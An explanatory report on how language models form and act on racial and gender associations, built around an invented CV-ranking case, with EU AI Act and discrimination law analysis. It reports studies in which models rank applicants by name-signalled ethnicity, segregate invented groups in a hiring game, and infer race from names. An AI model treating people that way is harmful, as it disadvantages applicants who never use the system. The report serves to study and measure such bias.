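# Bias and implicit categorisation by race and gender in language model outputs, and when high-risk rules apply

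## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous quantities of human writing, which connects groups of people with particular jobs, traits and levels of status. A learned connection, such as the one between "nurse" and women, is called an association. Employers and other organisations use language models to help them judge people, so an association can influence a decision about a person. Computer scientists try to measure when that happens. One question for lawyers in the European Union is whether a system counts as "high-risk" under the AI Act, the EU regulation on artificial intelligence adopted in 2024.

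In an invented example, a logistics company receives 200 applications for an accounting job. Its recruiter uses an assistant that a software firm has built on a general-purpose chatbot and sells for screening job applications. The recruiter uploads the CVs and the job advertisement and asks for a ranking. The assistant has no field for race or gender, and its instructions mention neither. An applicant called Lukas Weber comes fourth. Someone at the company then runs the list again, changing only the name on his CV to Mamadou Diallo, and the CV comes nineteenth. The company now has to find out whether the name caused the drop and what legal duties apply to the assistant.

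### How a prompt becomes a ranking

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again. A model asked to rank 200 CVs produces the ranking this way, one token at a time.

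A model's weights are useless before training. In pretraining, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it, developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. For text, a mistake is a poor prediction of what comes next. Information about who tends to work as a nurse or an accountant helps predict text, so the weights come to reflect it even though nobody writes a rule about it. In post-training, developers train the resulting "base model" further on chosen examples, or reward the outputs that people prefer and penalise the ones they dislike. This makes a chatbot less likely to voice stereotypes, but it may not remove the underlying association.

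A model needs other parts to become a product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that adds a chat interface, web access and other parts. The CV assistant is also a system. When the recruiter asks for a ranking, it assembles a prompt from the software firm's standing instructions, the job advertisement, the CVs and the request. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens. The applicant's name is part of that sequence, just like the degree and the years of experience, and nothing in the model's design stops it from affecting the result. In older software with fixed columns, an employer could at least delete the column for gender, but the model's input has no such column.

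### Three things called bias

"Bias" can mean a stereotyped association in text, as when an assistant drafting sample job descriptions always calls the nurse "she". It can also mean that a system serves some users less well than others, for instance because it misunderstands their dialect. Finally, it can mean a difference in decisions about people, such as ranking one applicant below another with the same CV. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, divides the subject in nearly the same way, into representational bias, quality of service and allocation.

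Poorer service affects the person typing. In the CV case that person is the recruiter, who may be getting excellent service while a bad ranking harms the applicant, who never uses the assistant. Much of the research on service is therefore only indirect evidence about hiring. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) cites earlier findings that users whom a model took to be men received longer and more detailed answers than women did, and that recommendations of neighbourhoods and colleges matched the real lives of Black users less well than those of white users. These findings are about chatbot users, so they don't establish how chatbots treat the people they assess.

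Researchers also distinguish harms of portrayal, which lie in how a system depicts a group, from harms of allocation, which lie in who gets a job, a loan, information or some other resource. *Position is Power* (2025) takes this distinction from earlier work by Solon Barocas and others, and counts unequal service as a harm of allocation. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) also treats unequal service and harms of allocation as closely related, because both distribute resources, status or opportunities along the lines of an existing social hierarchy. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) lists poor service separately and includes in it the alienation people feel when a system fails to recognise who they are. A separate category seems better for practical purposes, because poor service can leave users worse off in ways that a record of jobs or loans would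 not show.

One output can carry both kinds of harm. If the assistant explains its ranking by calling a woman "supportive" and a man with the same record "decisive", the adjectives are a matter of portrayal and the rank is a matter of allocation. The 2026 review's description of allocational bias as "a direct consequence" of representational bias is too strong as a general rule. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate a salary, recommend jobs and write a short rationale for the same candidates. The same changes of identity affected the three outputs differently, so checking only the rationales would have given a different view of a model from checking only the salaries. For the logistics company, polite, even-handed wording in the assistant's explanations is therefore weak evidence that its rankings are fair.

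### Could infer, does infer, depends on

A cue is a detail that suggests someone belongs to a group, such as a first name, a dialect, a school or an address. Implicit categorisation means treating people according to an inferred group when no field or instruction in the system names that group. Researchers need different evidence to show the inference and the difference in treatment.

A model is able to infer a group if it can name the group from the cues when asked. Keita and colleagues tested this on their own materials, which consisted of twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymised CVs. The versions presented a man and a woman from each of six racial or ethnic groups, with the work history, education and skills unchanged. On a sample of 504 versions, four models named the intended group in 98.5 to 100% of answers when the profile was Arab, Asian, Black or Hispanic. The figure was 48% for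 Native American profiles and 8% for white ones, mostly because the models answered that they could not tell. Besides a name, each profile had a line about affiliations, and the Arab, Asian and Hispanic ones mentioned a language. The white profiles mentioned things like an alumni network and local volunteering, which fit many people. A name alone would usually give a model less to go on.

A model does infer a group if something like a guess forms unprompted during ordinary use. This is harder to show, since the guess need not appear in the answer. Neplenbroek and colleagues simulated users who asked three models for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that stereotypes link with some group. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a person's group from the numbers a model computes while producing its answer. Even when the simulated users had given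 no information about their own group, the probes' predictions leaned towards the stereotyped one, particularly for gender and race. For some groups this happened even when users explicitly said they belonged to a different group, as in the paper's opening example, where a man talks about clothing design and the model then treats him as a woman. Before each measurement, however, the researchers inserted a sentence of the form "I think the gender of this user is". Because that sentence raises the subject, some of what they measured may be a guess that the sentence prompted, which shows only that the model could infer the group.

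An output depends on the group if changing only the group changes the output. This dependence matters most to the applicant, and a model can infer the group without it. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked inside three small open models for a pattern of activity that tracks how expert a person seems. They built it by subtracting the model's average internal state on novice statements ("I'm just starting to learn about this topic") from its average state on expert ones. They then artificially added the pattern while the models answered whether to hire a candidate. In the smallest model, this raised the share of positive answers from about 50% to 75%, and subtracting the pattern lowered it to 25%, so the pattern can affect decisions. Demographic details also shifted the pattern. Yet when they gave the models 111 CVs for an IT post, with names altered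 to signal race and gender, hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups.

This result is somewhat reassuring, but a test of 111 CVs for one kind of job could miss a modest gap, and yes-or-no answers can hide small differences. Two candidates may both get a "yes" even though a small difference in apparent competence would put one well above the other in a ranked list. The models are also small and some years old, so the result is better evidence that a model can infer race or gender without its answer depending on it than it is evidence about any product now on sale.

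It is just as easy to see racial bias where there is none, because a rank can change with the name for reasons unrelated to race. Keita and colleagues cite earlier studies in which results changed with the number of tokens in a name or the wording of the prompt, and in which identical requests returned different answers. Mr Diallo's fall from fourth to nineteenth on a single run is therefore little more than a reason to investigate. The company would need to test many names over repeated runs before it could say that the assistant's rankings depend on race.

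### Discrimination in law

A protected characteristic is an attribute, such as race or sex, on which discrimination law forbids unjustified differences in treatment. Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights lists many, including ethnic origin, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025), an introduction to the AI Act for computer scientists, reads the list as closed. The list's opening words, "any ground such as", suggest it is open, but race and sex are on it under either reading. The Charter mainly binds public bodies, and scholars dispute how far it applies between private parties. EU directives, such as the Race Equality Directive of 2000, provide a stronger legal basis for claims against a private employer.

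Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Under the Race Equality Directive, the comparison is with how another person "is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation". The words "would be" allow a hypothetical comparison, and testing the same CV under two names comes close to one. Meding stresses that EU law does not require intent to discriminate. This is important for software, which has no intentions in the ordinary sense, and for a recruiter who never noticed the difference in treatment.

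Indirect discrimination is a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. Suppose the assistant marked down every CV with a gap of more than a year. The rule would be the same for everyone, but it would disadvantage women more wherever more women than men stop work to raise children. The company could defend the rule by showing that it pursued a legitimate aim by appropriate means. This defence is far narrower for direct discrimination. The rough US counterparts of direct and indirect discrimination are disparate treatment and disparate impact.

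It is not always obvious whether a language model discriminates directly or indirectly. If the assistant ranks Mr Diallo lower because his name signals African origin, the discrimination looks direct. If it ranks him lower because of some feature of his CV that correlates with origin, the discrimination looks indirect, and outsiders may struggle to tell which happened. Some disadvantages also appear only in combination, for example when they affect Black women but neither Black men nor white women. According to Meding, it remains an open question whether the EU's Court of Justice recognises such intersectional discrimination as a separate form.

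### Purpose and treatment

The AI Act sorts systems by risk into four levels, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. The top level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring. The second covers high-risk systems, such as software that sorts CVs or scores credit, which companies may sell and use only if they meet the Act's strictest duties. Certain other systems have transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine, and the rest have very few duties under the Act. General-purpose AI models, the language models behind chatbots, have their own rules. Most duties fall on the provider, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* page defines as the party that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer is the party that uses the system in its work. In the invented case, the software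 firm is the provider of the assistant, the logistics company is the deployer, and the developer of the underlying model is the provider of a general-purpose AI model. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules for uses like recruitment, which now apply from 2 December 2027 according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline.

High-risk status depends mainly on the use the provider intends for the system, as shown by its instructions, marketing and technical documents. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers systems intended to "analyse and filter job applications" and to evaluate candidates (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Annex III*). The software firm sells its assistant for this purpose. The European Commission's draft guidance on classification, published in May 2026, includes an example very close to the invented case, in which a tool scores and ranks candidates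 for recruiters, who can overrule it. The draft classes the tool as high-risk and mentions that it could rank candidates of a certain gender low. That danger helps explain why recruitment is on the list, but a tool doesn't have to be biased to be covered. Leaving aside the exemption for systems with minor or preparatory tasks, a ranking tool is high-risk before anyone has tested it and remains so even if every test finds equal treatment.

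A biased system can also fall outside the high-risk category. The European Commission says the recruitment heading does not cover a tool that helps applicants tailor their own CVs to a vacancy, because the applicant controls it and the employer never sees its advice. If this tool suggested more modest wording to women than to men with the same record, the bias could harm women's applications, but it would not make the tool a high-risk recruitment system. If the Commission's 2021 estimate, reported by Meding, is roughly right, only 5 to 15% of AI systems are high-risk, so such cases would not be rare.

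Discrimination law concerns how people fare, whatever risk class the system belongs to. It also fills a gap in the rules for high-risk systems. Meding finds that the Act's specific rules on bias mostly cover the data that goes into a high-risk system, and cover its outputs only if the system keeps learning after release. Discrimination law would therefore still largely govern the ranking Mr Diallo receives. Consistent with this, the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that a system's appearance among their examples does not make its use lawful.

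The logistics company therefore has to make two judgements, which need different evidence. It can begin with the software firm's manual, contract and sales pages to classify the assistant, but it has to run the assistant on matched CVs and compare the rankings to learn whether the assistant treats applicants equally.

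## How associations in training text reach a model's answers

### From neighbouring words to probabilities

Some words appear near each other much more often than others. "King" often appears near "queen", "reign" and "crown", so someone who has never met the word can get a fair idea of its meaning from the words around it. Such patterns also carry social information. *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep*, an article on the psychology of bias, lists findings that words for women occur more often near words about nursing and words for men near words about doctors, and that African American names occur near negative words more often than European American names do. Many of these patterns also occur in children's books and television shows. The individual sentences can be harmless, but thousands of remarks about a nurse and her car link "nurse" with women even if nobody expresses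 a view about who should be a nurse.

A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of up to thousands of numbers. Pretraining adjusts these numbers along with the model's other weights. Tokens that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors, because similar vectors produce similar predictions. The model then passes the vectors through many layers, which mix in information from the rest of the text, so "nurse" gets one vector in a sentence about a hospital and another in a sentence about sharks. *AI biases as asymmetries*, a review, describes the word vectors and the attention heads, which do this mixing, as a record of uneven word co-occurrence. Models could not work without this unevenness, because they need it to tell that "crown" fits "king" better than "bicycle" does.

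To predict the next token, the model compares the vector it has computed for the end of the text with a vector for every token in its vocabulary. A closer match gives a higher score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. Associations in the vectors therefore affect how probable each token is.

Training pushes these probabilities towards the proportions in the text. The penalty for each token in the text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Suppose that in some training text "The nurse said that" leads to "she" in 90% of cases and to "he" in 10%. A model that gives each word 50% has an average penalty of 0.69. A model that gives them 90% and 10% has an average penalty of 0.33, the lowest possible for this text. Training would therefore keep moving an even-handed model towards giving "she" 90%.

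### The embedding test

These vectors are also called embeddings, and researchers can use them to measure associations directly. In 2017 the computer scientists Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan published the Word Embedding Association Test. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words with two keys and psychologists compare their speed under different pairings. Most people are faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do. The embedding test instead measures the cosine similarity between target words, such as men's and women's names, and attribute words, such as career and family terms, as *Bias in AI systems* describes. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

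Each target word *w* gets a score, which is its mean similarity to one set of attribute words, *A*, minus its mean similarity to another set, *B*:

$$s(w,A,B) = \text{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(w,a) - \text{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(w,b)$$

The effect size *d* compares two sets of target words, *X* and *Y*. It is the difference between their mean scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores of all the target words:

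$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x,A,B) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y,A,B)}{\text{std}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w,A,B)}$$

In this example with invented numbers, *X* contains "engineer" and "accountant", and *Y* contains "librarian" and "nurse".

| Target word | Mean similarity to "he" and "man" | Mean similarity to "she" and "woman" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| accountant | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
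| librarian | 0.28 | 0.32 | −0.04 |
| nurse | 0.21 | 0.37 | −0.16 |

The mean score is 0.10 for *X* and −0.10 for *Y*, a difference of 0.20. Dividing this by the standard deviation of the four scores, about 0.117, gives an effect size of about 1.7. The effect size cannot exceed 2 when the sets are of equal size. It measures how cleanly the two sets separate, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean a strong association. If all four scores were ten times smaller, the effect size would still be 1.7.

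Caliskan and her colleagues found that word vectors trained on web text reproduced many of the associations that people show on the Implicit Association Test. Their method is hard to apply to current chatbots because companies often keep the vectors private, and because post-training can change a model's answers in ways that a test of the vectors would not detect.

### What filtering and tuning change

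Developers can filter the text before pretraining, for example by removing pages full of slurs. This makes openly hostile output less likely. It does little to weaken the association between nurses and women, because a sentence about a nurse and her car contains nothing for a filter to catch.

Post-training includes instruction tuning, which uses example requests paired with good answers, and training on human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer. Both methods mainly affect the model's behaviour in situations that resemble the training examples. If raters mark down the claim that women are bad managers, the model becomes unlikely to produce it. The same model may still write "he" for an unnamed manager in a sample letter, a case that perhaps no rater saw. This is consistent with the internal differences that Fuentes and Mueller found behind even-handed hiring answers.

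Tuning may also correct the best-known problems and leave others alone. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models on 39 labelling and rating tasks, using names that suggest different ethnic groups. Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic names all tended to lower the ratings for self-discipline, but in hiring the direction reversed in all 19 models. The paper suggests that developers tuned specifically against name-based hiring discrimination because the public watches it closely and it is easy to test for. This explanation is plausible, but the ratings alone can't confirm it.

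### Models that pass the explicit tests

In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first gave GPT-4 three standard bias tests, and it did well. For example, when a question gave too little information to single anyone out, GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time. The researchers then ran two tests of their own on GPT-4 and seven other models, using 33,600 different prompts to cover 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

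In their word association test, a model receives a shuffled list of words and two labels, such as "Julia" and "Ben", and must write one label after each word. If the list mixes wedding words and office words, the score is the share of Julia's words that concern weddings, plus the share of Ben's words that concern the office, minus 1. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no bias. In one example, GPT-4 gave seven school subjects to "girl", five of them humanities or arts, and seven to "boy", five of them sciences or mathematics, so the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. In another, it gave all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black". Across the eight models, 19 of the 21 stereotypes appeared. The exceptions were negative associations with Asian and with Hispanic names.

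The word test forces a choice, so a model that leans only slightly towards "Ben" for each office word may still write "Ben" every time. The score is therefore better evidence of an association's direction than of its strength. Differences in model size also make the scores harder to interpret. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, which applied the test to medical topics, reports a mean score of 0.38, with 0.45 for ChatGPT-4o and 0.22 for a very small model. Larger models may learn associations more thoroughly, but a small model that sorts words haphazardly will also score close to zero.

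In Bai and colleagues' second test, the model makes a decision about two people. GPT-4 wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then suggested who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop. It also tended to recommend applicants with African, Asian, Hispanic and Arabic names for clerical work and applicants with white-sounding names for supervisory posts. The word test had found no average bias against Asian or Hispanic names, so a model that shows no average bias on that test may still make biased decisions.

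When GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt, a one-point rise in the word score was associated with about 2.7 times the odds of a stereotyped decision. This link is weaker evidence than it looks because the model's word list was already part of the text from which it produced the decision, and the researchers had built the decisions around the same stereotypes as the lists. Bias was smaller when GPT-4 gave a yes or no answer about one person at a time than when it compared two people. But a recruiter who asks for a ranking is asking for comparisons, so the results for pairs are closer to the CV case.

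The effect persists in later models. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word test with 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias in the original study. The mean scores were 0.41 for GPT-4.1, 0.59 for Claude Opus 4.1, 0.52 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.46 for Llama 3.3. They also tested models with reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Claude's score fell to 0.18 with reasoning, and o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 0.13. The scores for Gemini and Llama hardly changed. GPT-4.1 and o3 are different models, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap between their scores.

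Reasoning did not weaken every kind of association. Apsel and Jones ran a second experiment with words such as "cause", which is neutral but often appears near words for bad things, and found no similar drop. Among the social stereotypes, the drop was largest for race and guilt and close to zero for skin tone, where words like "dark" and "light" have many innocent uses. This is probably because reasoning helps some models identify and avoid notorious stereotypes, but would not correct associations they do not identify as sensitive.

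Whether a model recognises that a prompt is about race also seems to matter. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Meta's open model Llama 3 70B before and after post-training. Biased answers to explicit questions about race fell from 49.6% to 8.1%. In word association tasks, however, the share of answers that linked "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, where 50% would be even-handed. Measurements inside a smaller Llama 3 model suggested that the post-trained version treated "black" and "white" as colours, so the caution it had learned about race may not have been triggered. When the researchers replaced the internal vectors for the two words with vectors from a phrase about race, the biased share fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

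When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the colour words, the post-trained 70B model gave the biased answer only 38.5% of the time, which is below the even-handed level. CVs contain names, so this result is more relevant to the logistics company than the 91.4% figure, which does not apply to job applications.

### Copying and amplifying

Training text can misrepresent the world, and a model's output can differ from its training text. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) uses US census data to test the association that women are younger than men in the same occupations. The census shows no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce, but women appeared younger across occupations and social roles in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos. This was true even for production and service work,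 where women were older than men in each census year. Nine language models had learned the same association from text. In GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, roles more strongly linked with men were also more strongly linked with older age (a correlation of 0.87).

The researchers then had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 CVs for 54 occupations under men's and women's names that were similar in popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. On average, it made the women 1.6 years younger than the men and gave them 0.9 fewer years of relevant experience. ChatGPT also scored the CVs from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and each additional year of age raised men's scores by about 0.04 points more than women's, or 1.2 points over thirty years. That difference is small, but it could reorder applicants with nearly equal scores. Young women scored higher than young men, so the bias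 did not disadvantage women at every age. The CVs also differed in content as well as name, so the scores isolate the effect of gender less cleanly than a comparison of identical CVs would.

A filter for sexist remarks would miss an association like this one because the association is spread across ordinary pictures and sentences. The researchers criticise companies for relying too heavily on simplistic filtering (Stanford, 2025).

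A model can also exaggerate a skew it has learned accurately. If "she" has a probability of 90% and the software always picks the most probable token, "she" appears every time. Image generators, which work differently from language models, show some extreme cases. Women make up 48% of scientists in US labour data but only 1 to 18% of the scientists in the pictures that *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) examined. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) found that generated pictures of 75 professions followed labour statistics closely overall. The pictures exaggerated the share of men in stereotypically male jobs but stayed near the real figures for stereotypically female jobs.

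Language models can also over-represent women. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) followed OLMo 3, a fully open family of models, through its stages of post-training. Each version wrote stories about invented people with a given occupation and education, and in one setting it also had to choose their gender. The model chose women more often than their share of the US workforce would predict, except in heavily male-dominated jobs. Every stage of post-training raised the odds of a female label. The instruction-tuning examples had only a 7.7% surplus of female words, which is too small to explain the shift, according to the paper. A company that buys a product built on a language model therefore can't predict its bias from labour statistics, or even from a count of words in the training data.

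### Stereotypes about invented groups

A model can also form a stereotype while it is working. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) adapted a hiring game that psychologists had used with people. Yildirim (2026) reports in a news article, *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On*, that the team, from Princeton and the University of Chicago, tested 15 models. The model acts as a hiring consultant in a fictional city and fills 40 posts, one at a time. For each post it chooses among four applicants, knowing only which of four invented groups (the Tufa, the Aima, the Reku or the Weki) each belongs to. It then learns whether the hire succeeded. In the main version every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, from lawyer to dishwasher.

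The researchers measured segregation, meaning how far each group ended up in its own type of job. According to Yildirim, the models segregated the groups more than human players had, and o3 did so the most.

Wu and colleagues attribute this to too little exploration. Suppose the model happens to choose an Aima as its first lawyer. The hire probably succeeds, so the model chooses another Aima as a banker and another as a manager. Its record of the Aima is accurate, but it has no comparable record of other groups, and so no evidence that a Tufa would have done just as well.

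All applicants in this game are equally likely to succeed, so segregated hiring earns as many points on average as any other way of filling the posts. Models therefore have no incentive to return to more varied hiring, which helps explain which remedies worked. Asking the models to be fair had a limited effect. A bonus that shrank each time a model hired from the same group for the same type of job reduced segregation in almost all of them to below the level that random choice would produce. However, the researchers found that this bonus can lower the success rate when groups do differ in their suitability for particular jobs.

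To check whether the made-up names suggested certain jobs from the start, the researchers also had models fill single posts in hundreds of separate trials, with no earlier results to learn from. These trials showed hardly any pattern. No text connects the Tufa with law, so removing stereotypes from the training data could not have prevented the segregation. Training may still have caused the general tendency to extrapolate from a few cases, and newer and more capable models segregated more.

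This danger arises when a system has access to the outcomes of its earlier decisions, so the logistics company's assistant would face it only if it had a record of past hires in its prompt or some other form of memory. Knowing more about the applicants reduces the danger. In a similar task about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education lowered the segregation index by 0.70 on average, while adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. A real CV contains much more information, but some models in the refugee task still sorted people partly by ethnic group.

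### When an association is accurate

Some associations that models learn are true, such as that most nurses are women. Guilbeault and colleagues describe a long dispute between researchers who think common stereotypes capture real features of groups and those who think stereotypes exaggerate or invent them. The inaccurate association of working women with youth supports the second view, but it does not show that other associations are false. Accurate knowledge about groups is useful, for example, for answering questions about the workforce or estimating how many women's uniforms a hospital needs. Bai and colleagues add that a model without any such associations might be unable to detect stereotypes.

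In decisions about individuals, this defence often relies on the wrong statistic. An employer hiring a nurse needs to know which applicant would do the job better. Even if 90% of current nurses are women, that figure does not show that a woman who applies will be a better nurse than a man who applies.

The defence also weakens as information about the person accumulates. Suppose that 60% of one group and 50% of another pass an accounting exam. Group membership is a slight clue to whether a stranger passed, but it adds nothing once an applicant's CV records a pass. Models do not always give the specific fact priority. *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a story in which a person with wrinkles tries to help a person with smooth skin remember a party. A small Llama model still answered that the person with wrinkles had the poor memory, which fits the stereotype but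 contradicts the story.

The defence is hardest to answer when a CV contains little information and an accurate group average would improve the prediction. An employer that used the average might make slightly fewer mistakes overall, but it would disadvantage applicants who are better than their group's average and have no way to show it. Direct discrimination also depends on a comparison between individuals, which a group average does not change. Even if statistics showed some difference between accountants of German and of West African origin, they would not justify ranking the same CV lower under Mr Diallo's name than under Mr Weber's.

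## How a model sorts people when no race or gender field is given

### From a cue to a probability

Changing an applicant's name from Lukas Weber to Mamadou Diallo makes some origins more probable, though it doesn't establish where the applicant comes from. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It multiplies the odds that a person belongs to a group, before considering a cue such as a name, by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common the cue is inside the group as outside it.

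Suppose that 3,000 of 20,000 applicants (15%) belong to a group, and that a certain name is 12 times as common inside the group as outside. If 1.2% of the group and 0.1% of the others have the name, that makes 36 people inside the group and 17 outside. An applicant with the name therefore has a 68% chance (36 out of 53) of belonging to the group. Anyone who assumed that all 53 belonged to it would be wrong in 17 cases, or about a third.

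Now suppose the CV also mentions a cultural association whose members are five times as common inside the group. If the two cues are independent, the ratios multiply:

$$\frac{0.15}{0.85} \times 12 \times 5 \approx 10.6, \qquad \frac{10.6}{1 + 10.6} \approx 0.91$$

The probability is now about 91%, although neither cue states the applicant's origin.

The result depends on the starting share. If the group made up only 2% of applicants, the same name would give a probability of 20%. The result also assumes that the cues are independent, meaning that among people of the same group, those with the name are no more likely to belong to the association. Real cues often overlap. Someone outside the group may have the name through a parent or a spouse and belong to the association for the same reason. If, among people with that name, membership were only twice as common inside the group as outside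 it, the probability would be 81%. Using the full ratio of five would count some evidence twice. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) ran into this problem in *Who Gets Counted?* when they combined a language model's guess about a person's race with an estimate based on surname and address. Both had used the surname, and the combined probabilities were overconfident.

Training rewards a language model for using any cue that helps predict text, so its guesses about race or gender can shift much as they would under Bayes' rule, even though nobody programs it to apply the rule. But the group shares it starts from come from its training text and the prompt, and may be quite wrong for the people who applied to a particular company.

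### Why deleting the name leaves the group

A CV usually contains a first name and a surname, schools, languages, an address and perhaps clubs or voluntary work. A cover letter adds the writer's dialect and turns of phrase. A reference letter adds pronouns, and "she led the team" reveals the applicant's gender even with her name blacked out. In a conversation, earlier messages supply further cues. Some chatbots also store notes from past conversations and insert them into later prompts, so something a user mentioned in March can affect an answer in June. In the CV case, chat history and stored notes are mostly about the recruiter, but they would also cover an applicant who was interviewing with a chatbot or whom the recruiter had already discussed with the assistant.

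Weak cues can add up over a conversation. In the study by Neplenbroek and colleagues, some simulated users asked about stereotypically Asian things such as miso soup without stating their race. The probe for Google's Gemma 2 model predicted "Asian" in 98.8% of these conversations, compared with 7.4% of conversations about neutral things like bread and water. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 24.6% and zero, so the size of the effect varies greatly between models.

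When several cues point to the same group, computer scientists call it redundant encoding. Deleting one cue leaves the others in place. In the example above, deleting the name but leaving the association still gives a probability of 47%, three times the group's share of applicants. If the CV also names a school that is three times as common inside the group as outside it, the probability is 73%, higher than the name alone would give. The company could also delete the association, but schools and languages may matter for the job. Some cues are hard to spot. The CVs that ChatGPT wrote for Guilbeault and colleagues gave women less experience than men, so they would retain a faint signal of gender even without the names.

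### How well models guess ethnicity from names

Dasanaike (2026) measured how accurately language models guess a person's race or ethnicity when asked, in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*. The standard method for this in US research is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which applies Bayes' rule to census data on surnames and the racial make-up of areas. Dasanaike gave six language models a full name and a county and asked for one category. The main samples were 10,000 voters from Florida and 10,000 from North Carolina, where voters report their own race when they register. Each sample had equal numbers of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters.

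In Florida, Google's Gemini 3 Flash classified 83.8% of voters correctly, GPT-4o 78.5% and BISG 68.2%. GLM-4.7-Flash, a small open model, did worse than BISG, at 62.3%. The paper's abstract compares an accuracy of "up to 84.7%" with BISG's 68.2%, but these figures come from different samples. Gemini scored 84.7% on a set of 300 Florida voters on which BISG scored 79.8%, so its lead there was about 5 points, not the 16.5 that the abstract implies.

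Much of Gemini's advantage over BISG comes from first names, which BISG ignores. Without first names, Gemini's accuracy on the large Florida sample fell from 83.8% to 76.0%. Without the county, it fell only to 82.8%, as we would expect from redundant encoding. Gemini's advantage was largest for Black voters, of whom it identified 81.7% and BISG 48.8%. Adding party registration raised Gemini's accuracy on the small sample from 84.7% to 86.7%, but that is a difference of only six people.

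The comparison favours the models in some ways. BISG does best on white voters, so it would score higher on a sample with the racial make-up of the US population. North Carolina's voter file is also freely available online, so it may have been in the models' training data. This is less likely for Florida, which releases its file only on request.

Accuracy also depends on how distinctive a group's names are. Dasanaike asked Gemini to assign Lebanese voters to one of seven religious sects, and it was right 64.3% of the time overall. It identified 97.4% of Armenian Orthodox voters but only 12.2% of Roman Catholics, whose names may overlap with those of other Christians. The study covers no EU countries, so it gives no accuracy figure for a name like Mr Diallo's on a German CV. All these results also come from direct requests, so they show what a model can infer when asked, but not whether it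 does so while ranking applicants.

### When a model declines to guess

Some models often decline to categorise people from their names. Pipal and colleagues gave three models the names of nearly 20,000 North Carolina voters. Among voters who had reported one of the four main categories, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled 50.5%, and 89.3% of those labels were correct. It refused or answered "Unknown" for most of the rest. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 90.7%, and 78.6% of those labels were correct.

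On the voters whom both tools labelled, Haiku was right slightly less often than pyethnicity, a neural network trained on voter records (89.3% against 90.0%). Pyethnicity's overall accuracy was only 78.5% because it labels everyone, whereas Haiku mostly labelled the easier cases. When the researchers kept only the half of voters about whom pyethnicity was most confident, its accuracy rose to 94.1%. Haiku's advantage in accuracy, like some of Gemini's lead over BISG in Dasanaike's study, therefore depends on the choice of comparison.

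Haiku left white and Black voters unlabelled more often than Hispanic and Asian voters. It labelled 82% of Hispanic voters and 71% of Asian voters, but only 32.5% of white voters and 25% of Black voters. This distorts any statistic calculated from the labels. Black voters made up 25% of the sample, but their share estimated from Haiku's labels would be 9.7%.

Estimates of differences between groups can also be wrong. The white voters were on average 4.3 years older than the Black voters, but Haiku's labels gave a gap of 10.3 years. Most of the error arose because Haiku answered "Unknown" disproportionately often for older Black voters, so the voters it labelled Black were too young on average. Giving the labelled Black voters more weight cannot correct this, because they are not a representative sample of Black voters. Using pyethnicity to fill in the missing labels almost eliminated the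 error in the age gap. But the combined labels understated the difference in Democratic registration between Black and white voters by about half, because many of the labels were wrong.

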